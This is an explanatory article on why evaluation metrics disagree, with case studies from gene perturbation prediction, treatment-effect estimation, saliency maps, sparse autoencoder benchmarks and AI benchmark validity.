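1. Draw test cases at random, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original.
2. Score A and B on that same set with both metrics.
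3. Repeat a few thousand times, and count how often each system leads on each metric.

If A leads on the first metric in 98% of the draws of test cases and B leads on the second in 99%, the reversal is probably real. If B leads on the second in only 62%, that metric can't separate the two systems, and the paper has a clear result only on the first. Each draw must use the same cases for both systems, so that an unusually hard draw lowers both scores.

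The test cases must also be independent. Hundreds of cells that received the same perturbation are closer to one case than to hundreds, so researchers should resample perturbations instead of cells. Resampling test cases does not measure differences between training runs, so researchers must also train the model repeatedly to measure those.

With eight methods and four metrics, there are 28 pairs of methods and 6 pairs of metrics, so there are 168 chances to find a reversal. Some reversals will look convincing by luck, so a researcher who searches the whole table needs a stricter threshold than one who chose a single comparison in advance.

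Researchers can also check how consistently a single metric ranks systems by splitting the test cases into random halves, ranking the systems on each half, and computing tau between the two rankings. If two metrics each reach only about 0.6 on this check, a tau of 0.55 between them is little evidence that they measure different things.

### Six causes and how to test for them

| Cause of disagreement | Test |
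|---|---|
| The metrics measure different quantities | Change one part of the formula at a time until the rankings match |
| A parameter inside the metric, such as a cutoff | Recompute the ranking at several values |
| The reference that the metric measures change from | Recompute with another reference |
| Scores near the ceiling or floor | Compare the spread between systems with the spread between resamples |
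| Noise | Resample the cases, and split them in half |
| A different mix of subgroups | Build the table separately for each subgroup |

Liu and colleagues give a simple example from regression, where the mean absolute error and the root mean squared error can favour different models because they measure different quantities. One model might be off by 1 on each of five cases, while another is exactly right on four and off by 4 on the fifth. The second model has the lower mean absolute error (0.8 against 1) but the higher root mean squared error (1.79 against 1), because squaring gives large errors extra weight.

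Metrics often disagree for several reasons at once, so to separate them a researcher has to change one factor and hold the rest fixed. Three studies from 2026 come close to this, with varying success.

### The same errors with different weights

Bisht and Agarwal (2026), in *The Metric Picks the Winner*, describe an entry to a contest to predict how a line of human immune cells responds to drugs. They trained models on measurements for 14,026 compounds and tested them on compounds with a different molecular core from any in training. The metric is a weighted squared error. For each compound *c*, it adds up the errors over 12,995 genes:

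$$\text{wMSE}_c = \sum_{g} w_{g,c}\,(\hat{y}_{c,g} - y_{c,g})^2$$

Here *y* is the measured activity of gene *g*, *ŷ* is the prediction, and the weights *w* for each compound sum to 1. The team did not have the official weights at first, so they used substitute weights that were the same for every compound and lower for genes that vary a lot. The official weights differ from compound to compound and are largest for the genes that compound changes most distinctively.

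| Model | Error, substitute weights (rank) | Error, official weights (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network | 0.1113 (2) | 0.4977 (1) |
| Deep network with data on similar compounds | 0.1123 (3) | 0.5008 (2) |
| Average of the most similar compounds | 0.1166 (6) | 0.5105 (3) |
| Linear model, chemical descriptors | 0.1128 (4) | 0.5109 (4) |
| Linear model, molecular fingerprints | 0.1100 (1) | 0.5126 (5) |
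| Average response | 0.1155 (5) | 0.5390 (6) |

The linear model on fingerprints fell from first to fifth. In a paired bootstrap over 5,611 compounds, the second deep network beat the linear model by 0.012 under the official weights, with a 95% interval of 0.010 to 0.014. Nine of the 15 pairs of models keep their order across the two rankings, so Kendall's tau is 0.2. Bisht and Agarwal therefore overstate the change when they describe the rankings as almost the reverse of each other.

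The paper's explanation is that the official weights penalise the linear model for smoothing its predictions towards the average. However, the linear model's error is about 5% lower than that of the average response under both sets of weights, while the best deep network's advantage over the average response grows from 4% to 8% under the official weights. The ranking therefore seems to change because the deep network does better on the genes that each drug affects, not because the linear model does worse relative to the simplest baseline.

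This comes close to isolating one cause, since the models and the form of the metric stayed the same. But the deep networks' official scores come from two of the five test folds, while the substitute scores come from all five. Scoring both metrics on the same two folds would remove that difference.

The early mistake also affected the team's design choices. They left out the measured responses of similar compounds as inputs because including them made the network 1.9% worse, but they had tested this only with the substitute weights.

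### A cutoff inside the metric

In the gene perturbation study, the disagreement came from *N*, the number of top genes that the metrics use. With *N* at 50, the rankings by Precision and Overlap had a tau of 0.83. With *N* at 4,000, tau was 0.03, so the two metrics ranked the methods almost independently. The agreement between MSE and Pearson fell only from 0.77 to 0.66.

Precision and Overlap have nearly the same formula. Each counts the genes that appear in both the real and predicted lists, then divides by the length of the lists. They differ when a list has fewer than *N* genes, because Overlap shortens the comparison to the length of the real list and Precision shortens it to the length of the predicted list.

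Suppose *N* is 1,000 and a perturbation really changes 200 genes. For every model, Overlap compares the top 200 genes in each list. If a model predicts changes in 5,000 genes, Precision uses its top 1,000. At most 200 of those can be right, so the model can't score above 0.2. A model that predicts changes in only 100 genes can score 1.0. At a high *N*, Precision therefore depends heavily on how many genes a model lists.

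Those lists were far too long. Most of the methods predict a single pattern of activity for each perturbation, but the evaluation software needs one for every cell. It therefore copies the prediction many times, then runs a significance test that treats the copies as independent cells. With 100 copies and 100 unperturbed cells, the test statistic is 7.62 times as large as it would be for a single prediction. Across all methods, 67% of the 621 million combinations of perturbation and gene counted as significant changes. The figure was 69% even for the baseline that predicts an average unperturbed cell, and therefore no change.

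Panagopoulos and colleagues used a sign-flip test to check whether the reordering was more than noise. If changing *N* had no systematic effect, each dataset's changes in rank would be equally likely to go in the opposite direction. Six datasets allow 64 combinations of directions, and the smallest possible p-value is 2/64, or about 0.03. For Precision, 12 of the 15 comparisons between values of *N* reached that minimum. No other metric showed a systematic change after correction for multiple comparisons. The method with the best Precision at *N* = 50 was no longer best at the highest *N* in 87% of the dataset and fold combinations.

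The evidence that the ranking depends on *N* is strong, but it is less certain how much of this dependence comes from the copied predictions. The different cutoffs could cause some disagreement even if the lists had sensible lengths. Panagopoulos and colleagues restricted their final comparison to 200 genes or fewer, which reduces the problem but does not fix the test. Repeating the analysis with a significance test that doesn't count the copies would separate the two causes.

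### Agreement within and between families of metrics

A few months earlier, Panagopoulos had compared metrics for treatment effects, which are how much a treatment, such as a drug or an advertisement, changes a person's outcome. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the treatment, so researchers often use semi-simulated data, in which the people are real but a program generates both outcomes. Counterfactual metrics need both outcomes. One such metric, √PEHE, is the typical error in the estimated effect for each person. Companies with real data rely more on ranking metrics, such as the difference in outcomes between treated and untreated people among the 20% whom a model expects to benefit most.

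*Real vs. Semi-Simulated* (Panagopoulos, 2026) ranked 19 estimators on 111 semi-simulated datasets under three ranking metrics and three counterfactual metrics. The mean Kendall's tau was 0.355 among the ranking metrics and 0.256 between ranking and counterfactual metrics, a statistically significant difference (p = 4.5 × 10⁻⁶). Ignoring ties, two ranking metrics ordered about 68% of estimator pairs the same way, and a ranking metric and a counterfactual one did so for about 63%.

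Some disagreement between the families makes sense. An estimator that overstates everyone's treatment effect by the same amount has a high √PEHE but still ranks people in the right order. It would work well for deciding whom to treat first, even though its estimates of the effect itself would be poor.

Still, the gap is weak evidence that the families measure different things. One hundred of the 111 datasets are versions of IHDP, a single dataset of 747 people, so the p-value is little evidence about other data. Noise could also produce a gap, because the three ranking metrics use the same observed outcomes and a lucky set of outcomes can raise an estimator's scores on all three.

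There also seems to be an error in the IHDP scores. A neural network called DragonNet has the lowest √PEHE, at 0.65, but also the lowest policy value, which is the average outcome when people are treated only if the estimator predicts a benefit. DragonNet's policy value is 10.37, and the best estimator's is 17.14. These scores can't all be for the same people. A wrong treatment choice loses the size of the person's true effect, and it happens only if the estimator's error is at least that large. An estimator with a typical error of 0.65 therefore can't lose more than 0.65 on average.

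In the published IHDP averages, comparisons involving DragonNet contribute about 0.11 to the gap between the two kinds of agreement, slightly more than the whole reported gap of 0.100. Calculating the contribution separately for each version might give a different figure. Recomputing tau with one system left out at a time is an easy check on any disagreement table, and it would be especially useful here.

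On Twins, another dataset in the study, all 19 estimators have a √PEHE of 0.32 or 0.33. Their ranking depends mostly on later decimal places, so a low tau with another metric means very little.

### Do simple baselines beat deep learning?

All six causes matter in a dispute about gene perturbation that has continued since 2024. Several groups had trained foundation models, large neural networks that learn from the gene activity of millions of cells. The scGPT and scFoundation teams claimed their models could predict the effects of perturbations.

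*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested five foundation models and two other deep networks. The first task was to predict the effect of turning up two genes together. The baseline added the two genes' separate effects. If turning up gene A raises a third gene's activity by 1.0 on a logarithmic scale, and turning up gene B raises it by 0.5, the baseline predicts a rise of 1.5. The main metric was the distance between predicted and measured activity over the 1,000 most active genes. On 62 unseen pairs, all seven models had a larger error than the baseline.

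The second task was to predict the effect of perturbing a gene left unperturbed in the training data. None of the deep models tested on it consistently beat a small linear model, or even the average of all training responses. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) also reported that a simple method beat the best deep models. *Systema* (Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues, 2025) found that averages did about as well as three established models on ten datasets.

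Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity by Design*, replied that a model can score well on the usual metrics by predicting the average. The first of their two reasons is the choice of reference. Biologists often measure each change from unperturbed control cells and then correlate the predicted changes with the real ones, but many perturbations shift the same genes in the same direction. Suppose that perturbations change four genes by +2, +2, −2 and −2 on average, and that one particular perturbation changes them by +3, +2, −2 and −1. The average has a correlation of 0.97 with this response, although it contains no information about how this perturbation differs from the others. If the reference is instead the average perturbed cell, the true response is +1, 0, 0 and +1, and predicting the average means predicting zero for every gene.

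In 10,000 simulated datasets, the baseline's correlation score rose with the size of the shared shift (r = 0.54). The relationship was slightly stronger when Mejia and colleagues varied the shift in two real datasets.

Their second reason is that most perturbations affect only a few genes. An error averaged over thousands of genes mostly reflects the genes that did not change, and the average response predicts those well. Mejia and colleagues proposed a weighted squared error that emphasises the genes specific to each perturbation. When they corrected the average response for the 25 most distinctive genes out of 8,192, the weighted error changed much more than the ordinary one. The drug contest later adopted the same kind of weighting.

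The objection about the reference applies to correlations but not to the main metric of Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, which uses squared error, because a reference subtracted from both the prediction and the measurement cancels out. The objection about unaffected genes does apply to that metric. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues partly anticipated it on the first task by also measuring error on the genes that changed most from the control, and they got the same overall result. But that selection still favours genes that most perturbations change, whereas Mejia and colleagues select the genes that distinguish one perturbation from the others.

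In the 2024 version of *PerturBench*, a benchmark since revised, Wu, Wershof and colleagues criticise earlier comparisons for using only mean squared error. But the published version of the Ahlmann-Eltze paper also reports a correlation and results for several sets of genes.

The weighted error gives almost no weight to genes that a perturbation does not affect, so it barely penalizes a model that wrongly predicts changes in them. Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025), in *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, make a similar point about scoring only the most affected genes, which leaves out every negative example. They accept that shared shifts inflate the average's correlation when the control is the reference, but note that it is unclear what a good baseline would be with the new reference.

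Mejia and colleagues retrained GEARS, a deep model, to minimise the weighted error. On pairs of genes, its median weighted *R*² rose from −0.07 to 0.56, on a scale where 1 is perfect and predicting the average response can't score above 0. Some improvement was likely because training and the metric used the same weights, but an unweighted correlation on the most distinctive genes also improved. The gain was smaller on unseen genes, where the retrained model outperformed the average response only on the 5% of perturbations that affected the most genes.

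Most of the same researchers then ran a wider test, using 14 datasets and 13 metrics, in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* (Miller, Mejia and colleagues, 2025). Under the metrics that best separated good predictions from uninformative ones, deep models beat the average, the control and linear baselines. They beat the sum of the two separate effects, the baseline that had won the first task, only in some cases. *Diversity by Design* did not include that baseline.

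The mix of test cases explains part of the remaining disagreement. Li, You and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models*, found that weak perturbations often produce high scores on metrics that compare whole patterns of activity, because the perturbed cells hardly differ from normal ones. A test set full of weak perturbations therefore pushes every model's score towards the maximum. Curation also affects scores. Sun, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines*, found that the accuracy of a majority vote was 0.62 to 0.80 on curated benchmarks but collapsed on the full, unfiltered data.

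Some metrics also have a ceiling that no model can pass. *Score Distributions, Not Cells* (2026) examines metrics based on identifying which perturbation a single cell received. Cells that received different perturbations often look alike, so accuracy stops rising as models get larger. Averaging over many cells before identifying the perturbation avoids much of this problem.

*Where Simple Baselines Fail* (2026) sorts the perturbations in nine datasets by how well a simple baseline predicts them. The baseline nearly solved about 40% of the evaluations and did poorly on 30%. On the ones where it did poorly, deep models were better at predicting which genes change and in which direction, but not how much they change. An average over all perturbations hides this advantage. But choosing cases where the baseline fails favors any other method, even one that is no better overall. Checking whether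 the baseline wins on the cases where the deep models fail would show how much of the advantage comes from the selection.

The evidence now supports narrower claims than those in the rival papers' titles. The deep models tested in 2025 did not reliably beat an average or a linear model on overall error. For most genes, three of the foundation models gave the same prediction whatever the perturbation, and no metric can make such predictions informative. Deep models often beat the average on metrics that emphasise what is distinctive about a perturbation, but the margin can be small, as with the 8% in the drug contest. For pairs of genes, adding the two individual effects is still a strong baseline.

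"Simple" and "deep" are also poor categories for a general claim. The best method in the October 2026 comparison was a random forest, which is neither a linear baseline nor a deep network. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* (2026) also reports success with a method without neural networks, but on a different task, predicting how a new group of cells responds to a known stimulus. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Barkmann and colleagues, 2026), a review with the same first author as the original critique, treats the question as unsettled.

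A laboratory can more easily choose a metric for its own purposes. If it wants a shortlist of genes whose perturbation has an unusual effect, it should use a metric that emphasises distinctive changes and include the average response as a baseline. If it needs accurate activity levels for all genes, ordinary squared error is a reasonable choice, and the average response may be hard to beat.

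## Testing a metric on cases where the answer is known

Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside trained models. They have no known correct explanation to compare theirs with, whereas biologists can compare a predicted pattern of gene activity with a measured one. An explanation that looks sensible can still be wrong, but researchers can build cases where they know the answer and check which metrics give the right one.

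Researchers can test a metric on known cases in three main ways. They can damage a system's output by known amounts, for example by deleting 5%, 10% and 20% of the words from a good translation, and check that the score falls as the damage increases. They can score a random or empty system to see what score is possible without learning anything. Or they can generate data from a structure they chose and check that systems which recover more of that structure score higher.

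### Saliency maps and random networks

A saliency map highlights the pixels that most affected a network's classification of a picture. A map that traces a dog's outline looks convincing even though an edge detector would trace the same outline without using the network.

Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a map that explains a network must depend on the network's weights. For example, if the output is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, a gradient-based explanation is the pair (*w*₁, *w*₂), so changing the weights changes the explanation. They replaced trained weights with random ones, in the whole network or one layer at a time, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they compared maps from a network trained on the correct labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable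 AI* (2024), two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, failed because their maps did not depend on the weights or the training data.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reached a different result using pictures that contain two objects, such as a digit and a shape. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the shape, so the researchers knew which object each map should highlight. Guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. The original result therefore depended partly on the pictures. If a picture contains only one object, maps from trained and random networks may both highlight it.

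*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) compared six explanation methods on four datasets. The methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most, and practitioners often resolved the disagreements with ad hoc rules. A randomisation test can rule out some methods, but two methods that both depend on the weights can still contradict each other. To choose between them, researchers need a case like the digit and the shape, where they know the right answer. Randomisation is still a common first check. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends it to networks that locate objects, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a newer type of image classifier.

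### What a sparse autoencoder does

Much of the recent argument about interpretability metrics concerns sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, one per neuron, and single neurons are hard to interpret. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that the model represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature is then a pattern across many neurons, called a direction, and these patterns overlap.

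An SAE tries to undo this by rewriting the model's activity **x** as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_{j} z_j\, \mathbf{d}_j$$

The encoder computes the strengths *z*, most of which are zero, and the decoder stores the directions **d** and a constant **b**. A latent is a strength paired with its direction. Researchers typically train the encoder and decoder to minimise the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the strengths, hoping that each latent will correspond to one concept.

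Nobody has a list of a real model's true features, because the model's activity alone doesn't determine them. The activity (3, 4) could be 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), which uses two features, or 5 × (0.6, 0.8), which uses one. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (Lee, Davies and colleagues, 2025) cites the general point that infinitely many such decompositions exist.

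Choosing the sparsest decomposition doesn't solve the problem. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) give the example of pigs and mammals. If an SAE has one latent for each concept, a text about a pig activates both. The SAE can activate only one of them by learning "pig" and "mammal except pig" instead, which is sparser but a worse account of what a mammal is.

Researchers therefore rely on proxy metrics:

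- Reconstruction error is the squared distance between the model's activity and the SAE's version of it. Papers often report explained variance instead, where 1 is perfect.
- Sparsity is the average number of active latents per token.
- Sparse probing picks the *k* latents that best distinguish, say, French text from other text, trains a simple classifier on those alone, and reports its accuracy.
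- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains a classifier for each of several related classes, such as professions, and switches off the *N* latents that matter most for one of them. The score is the fall in that classifier's accuracy minus the average fall in the others. If accuracy for nurses drops by 20 points and for the other professions by 5, the score is 0.15.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse two things, such as profession and gender, and measures how much of the bias disappears when researchers switch off the latents for gender.

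These metrics rank SAEs differently. Karvonen and colleagues scored more than 200 SAEs on eight metrics. Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries so that the first latents must work on their own. They were slightly worse at reconstruction but came first on five of the eight metrics, including sparse probing, TPP and SCR.

### Random and damaged autoencoders

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with some parts fixed at random values. They report that these baselines match fully trained SAEs, for example scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability and 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing.

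The baseline that came closest overall still allowed a lot of learning, because each direction could move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at or above 0.8. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given feature, with a similarity of around 0.02. A rotation within the limit can raise that to about 0.6. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58, so reconstruction does detect the difference. Sparse probing was worse at detecting it, scoring 0.70 at one sparsity level with both learned directions and frozen random ones.

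In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (May 2026) damaged a real SAE in two ways. One version had a shuffled decoder, so each latent was active at the right times but added the wrong direction. The other had random weights and the original level of sparsity.

| Metric | Intact SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
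| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Sparse probing did not detect the shuffled decoder at all, because it uses only the strengths of the latents, not their directions. It also gave the SAE with random weights a high score, roughly two-thirds of the way from guessing (about 0.50) to the intact SAE's score. SCR detected both kinds of damage. TPP probably did too, but its score for the intact SAE had a standard deviation of 0.029 over three runs, so the drop is less certain than Chanin suggests.

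To get a series of SAEs that should improve in order, Chanin saved four SAEs at 28 points in training and checked whether their scores rose. TPP rose when it switched off 10 latents but fell for all four SAEs when it switched off 50 or more. SCR fell for two of the four even at its usual setting of 10. Chanin treats a falling score as proof that the metric is measuring something other than quality. This assumes that longer training always gives better features, which nobody can check on a real model. Reconstruction certainly improved during training, but the features might not have.

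### Planting the true features

Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the features first. Korznikov and colleagues used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as features, generated artificial activity with about 20 of them active at a time, and trained four types of SAE on it. In the more realistic of their two set-ups, some features were much more common than others. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance there, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%.

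Chanin used a larger artificial model from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026). It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About two-thirds of the features form family trees, in which a feature like "dog" can be active only if its parent "animal" is, and never together with a sibling like "bird". To generate one example, the program selects the active features, gives each a random strength, and adds up their directions into a single vector, which is the only input the SAEs receive.

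Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five types at seven levels of sparsity. Each had 4,096 latents, so Chanin assumed that it would learn roughly the 4,096 most common features. Two scores then measured how well it had done:

- The direction score (GT-MCC) pairs the SAE's directions with true ones as favourably as possible and averages their cosine similarity.
- The firing score (GT-F1) matches each latent to a true feature, treats the latent's activity as a verdict on whether that feature is present, and computes F1.

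A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can learn a feature's direction correctly but detect the feature's presence poorly. Suppose a latent has exactly the right direction, but its activation is 5 when the feature is present and 1 when it is absent. If any nonzero activation counts as a detection and the feature is present half of the time, the latent has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, for an F1 of 0.67.

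Finally, Chanin built artificial versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR. A probing task might ask whether feature 1,347 is active, or whether features 17 and 1,098 both are. These are the Spearman correlations between the metrics and the two true scores across the 35 SAEs:

| Metric | Latents used or switched off | Direction score | Firing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
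| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combined features | 16 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing tracked the direction score much better than it tracked the firing score, even though it doesn't use the directions. The latent with strengths of 5 and 1 shows how this can happen. A classifier can put its threshold at 3 and be right every time, so unnecessary weak activity doesn't lower the probing score. Such activity doesn't affect the direction score either. Shuffling the decoder also leaves both scores unchanged, since the SAE still has the same set of directions.

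Sparse probing was much worse at separating good SAEs from better ones. With 16 latents, its accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, while their direction scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Each task had no more than 3,000 test examples, so the ranking depended on at most a few dozen mistakes per task. Combined features are harder to detect, which may be why the correlation was higher for them.

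Metrics have a similar problem on real models. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE on a language model, three times each from different random starts. On many metrics, including sparse probing with a single latent, a different variant scored best in each of the three rounds. A version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of 5 did better, but it found only small differences between the variants.

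TPP at its usual setting of 10 latents had no correlation with the direction score and a negative correlation with the firing score. As a control, Chanin ran it on rare features that the SAEs had no latents for, where its scores should not have reflected SAE quality. Its correlation with the direction score there was 0.42. Chanin tentatively suggests that TPP responds to how an SAE mixes common and rare features. Noise is probably another problem, because TPP scores at this setting are tiny. Over five runs on one real SAE, they averaged 0.025 with a standard deviation of 0.010.

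The evidence against TPP is weaker than the study's advice to avoid it implies. On three altered versions of the artificial model, TPP's correlation with the direction score was between 0.65 and 0.77. But each of those tests used only nine SAEs, including three that were deliberately broken and one that was perfect, so a metric could reach a high correlation just by telling the broken ones from the perfect one.

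The evidence against SCR is stronger. Chanin built an oracle, an SAE with the true directions and exactly the right strengths, yet 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher on SCR. This may be because a perfect SAE needs only one latent per feature, so switching off ten latents removes the unwanted feature and nine others, some of which the classifier may need.

The planted features also help with the disagreement over Matryoshka SAEs. Two of the five metrics that favoured them were TPP and SCR, which is a reason for doubt. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs recovered the true features best, despite their poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one after another, had the best reconstruction but recovered the features poorly. When the features overlapped more, these SAEs got better at reconstruction and worse at recovery. Ranking types of SAE by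 reconstruction error would therefore have favoured the wrong one, much as selecting images to suit FID lowered the distance without improving the images.

### Will the results carry over to real models?

The main objection is that a metric can pass on artificial data and fail on a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept this. The features in their artificial data are all straight directions, but those in a real model may not be, and nobody knows how many features a language model has or how they depend on one another. Most importantly, they say, there may be "unknown unknowns" that nobody has thought to include.

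Their best reply is that success on the artificial model is a minimum requirement. The model is built to satisfy the assumptions behind SAEs, so an SAE that fails there is unlikely to work on a real model. The same argument applies to metrics. If a metric ranks a perfect SAE below flawed ones in a simple case, researchers have no good reason to trust it in a complicated one. Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it, and Chanin doesn't claim that sparse probing is correct for language models. Even a failure is informative only if the artificial task resembles the real one, and TPP's better results on the altered models are a reason for caution.

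They also reply that their artificial model reproduces patterns found in real models, such as the strengths of Matryoshka SAEs. This is partly circular, because some of those patterns come from SAEBench, and Chanin then used the artificial model to judge SAEBench's metrics. Other patterns don't depend on the disputed metrics. For example, simple classifiers trained directly on a language model's activity detect concepts better than SAEs do. The same happened on the artificial data, where the classifiers had an F1 of 0.97 and the best SAE had 0.88.

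Making the test cases more realistic is a more convincing answer. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to change one attribute of a photograph, such as a bird's breast from plain to spotted, and checked the results by hand. Their metric measures whether the latents for "spotted" switch on. Its score fell almost to zero for untrained and random SAEs, while on one existing metric the untrained SAE scored higher than the trained ones. Klotz and colleagues designed both the test and the metric that passed it, so other groups should repeat the comparison.

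Researchers can also plant a known effect in real data. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) did this for audits that test whether a combination of identities affects a language model's output beyond the sum of each identity's separate effect. Many audits flag a combination if it differs from the reference group by more than either identity does alone. Suppose a model rates women 3 points higher on anxiety and Muslims 4 points higher on depression. If the two effects add up, Muslim women are √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from the reference group, so the audit flags them even though the combination has no additional effect.

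Rahul and colleagues built datasets from real models' answers, keeping the effect of each separate identity but removing any effect of combining them. Across 150 such datasets, the usual rule wrongly flagged an average of 66.1 of 738 groups. Their method, which compares each group with the sum of the separate effects, wrongly flagged an average of 0.09. When they planted effects of known size, their method found 84% of them and a corrected version of the usual rule found 32%. When they made the data more realistic by rounding the answers to a questionnaire scale, their method raised at least one false alarm in 20% of datasets, although they had designed it to do so in only 5%.

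The same approach could work for SAEs. Researchers could add a chosen direction to a real model's activity whenever a text mentions chess, train several SAEs on the result, and check whether a metric gives higher scores to the SAEs that recover that direction best. The model's own features would keep any complications that artificial data leaves out, but the planted feature would be only as complicated as the researchers made it.

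## Whether benchmarks with the same label measure the same thing

Nobody knows how to plant a known amount of reasoning or fairness in a language model, as researchers can with a direction in its activity. For constructs like these, psychologists give people several tests and compare how closely the results agree. Two tests of anxiety should rank people in much the same order (convergent validity), and a test of anxiety should agree less with a test of ambition (discriminant validity). The same checks apply when a paper adds a second benchmark to support a claim about reasoning. The second benchmark helps only if it also measures reasoning and doesn't share the first one's faults.

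### When a shared format looks like a shared trait

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring each of several traits by each of several methods and putting all the correlations in one matrix. In an invented example, researchers test language models for reasoning and for fairness. Each test has a multiple-choice version and a version with written answers, which another language model grades. Of the variation in scores on any test, 30% comes from the trait, 50% from how well models handle the format, and 20% is noise. If traits and formats are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the share of variation they have in common:

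| | Reasoning, multiple choice | Fairness, multiple choice | Reasoning, written | Fairness, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, multiple choice | (0.80) | | | |
| Fairness, multiple choice | 0.50 | (0.80) | | |
| Reasoning, written | 0.30 | 0.00 | (0.80) | |
| Fairness, written | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.50 | (0.80) |

The numbers in brackets are correlations between two different tests of the same trait in the same format. Someone who finds that a new multiple-choice reasoning test correlates 0.80 with an old one might report excellent convergent validity, but the correlation would still be 0.50 if the new test measured fairness instead. These tests fail by Campbell and Fiske's standards because reasoning tests in different formats correlate only 0.30, less than the 0.50 between tests that share only a format.

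With the same numbers, adding one written test to a multiple-choice test improves the measurement of reasoning more than adding any number of multiple-choice tests. Reasoning accounts for 30% of the variance in scores on one multiple-choice test and 33% in the average of two. Even with a thousand, the share can't exceed 37.5%, because averaging reduces noise but not the effect of the shared format. The share is 46% in the average of one multiple-choice test and one written test.

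### Fifty-six benchmarks, sorted by label

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks, using up to 1,000 questions from each. They couldn't fill in a complete matrix of concepts and formats with existing benchmarks, so they grouped the benchmarks by what their creators said they measured. They put 17 under four capability concepts (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation) and 39 under seven safety concepts, such as refusal, bias and privacy. They then computed Spearman's rho between the model rankings for every pair of benchmarks.

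They first dropped eight benchmarks, four because the best model barely beat the median one and four because scores depended on how models formatted their answers. For one of the latter four, the prompt required a single-word answer, but 52 of the 1,000 questions needed two words (such as "west north"), and 47 models got all 52 wrong.

The average correlation between benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 higher for capabilities than for safety. For refusal, bias and safety detection (spotting harmful text), correlations were often close to zero or negative. Two benchmarks labeled "bias" can therefore rank models in unrelated orders, and a claim that one model is less biased than another may hold on only one of them.

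With summarisation excluded, two capability benchmarks with the same label correlated no more strongly, on average, than two with different labels. For example, two reasoning benchmarks ranked the models about as similarly as a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark did.

A ranking ignores which questions each model got right, so Desai and colleagues also used item response theory, a method from exam design. In its simplest form, each model has an ability θ, each question has a difficulty *b*, and

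$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a model one point above it has a 73% chance. For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers hid a fifth of the answers and predicted them once with a single ability per model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. If separate abilities barely raise the AUROC of the predictions, a single ability is enough for both benchmarks.

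| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Same capability label | 0.012 | 0.011 to 0.012 |
| Same safety label | 0.0323 | 0.0319 to 0.0326 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 | 0.015 to 0.018 |
| Both knowledge | 0.002 | 0.0019 to 0.0024 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 | 0.010 to 0.011 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 | 0.060 to 0.064 |

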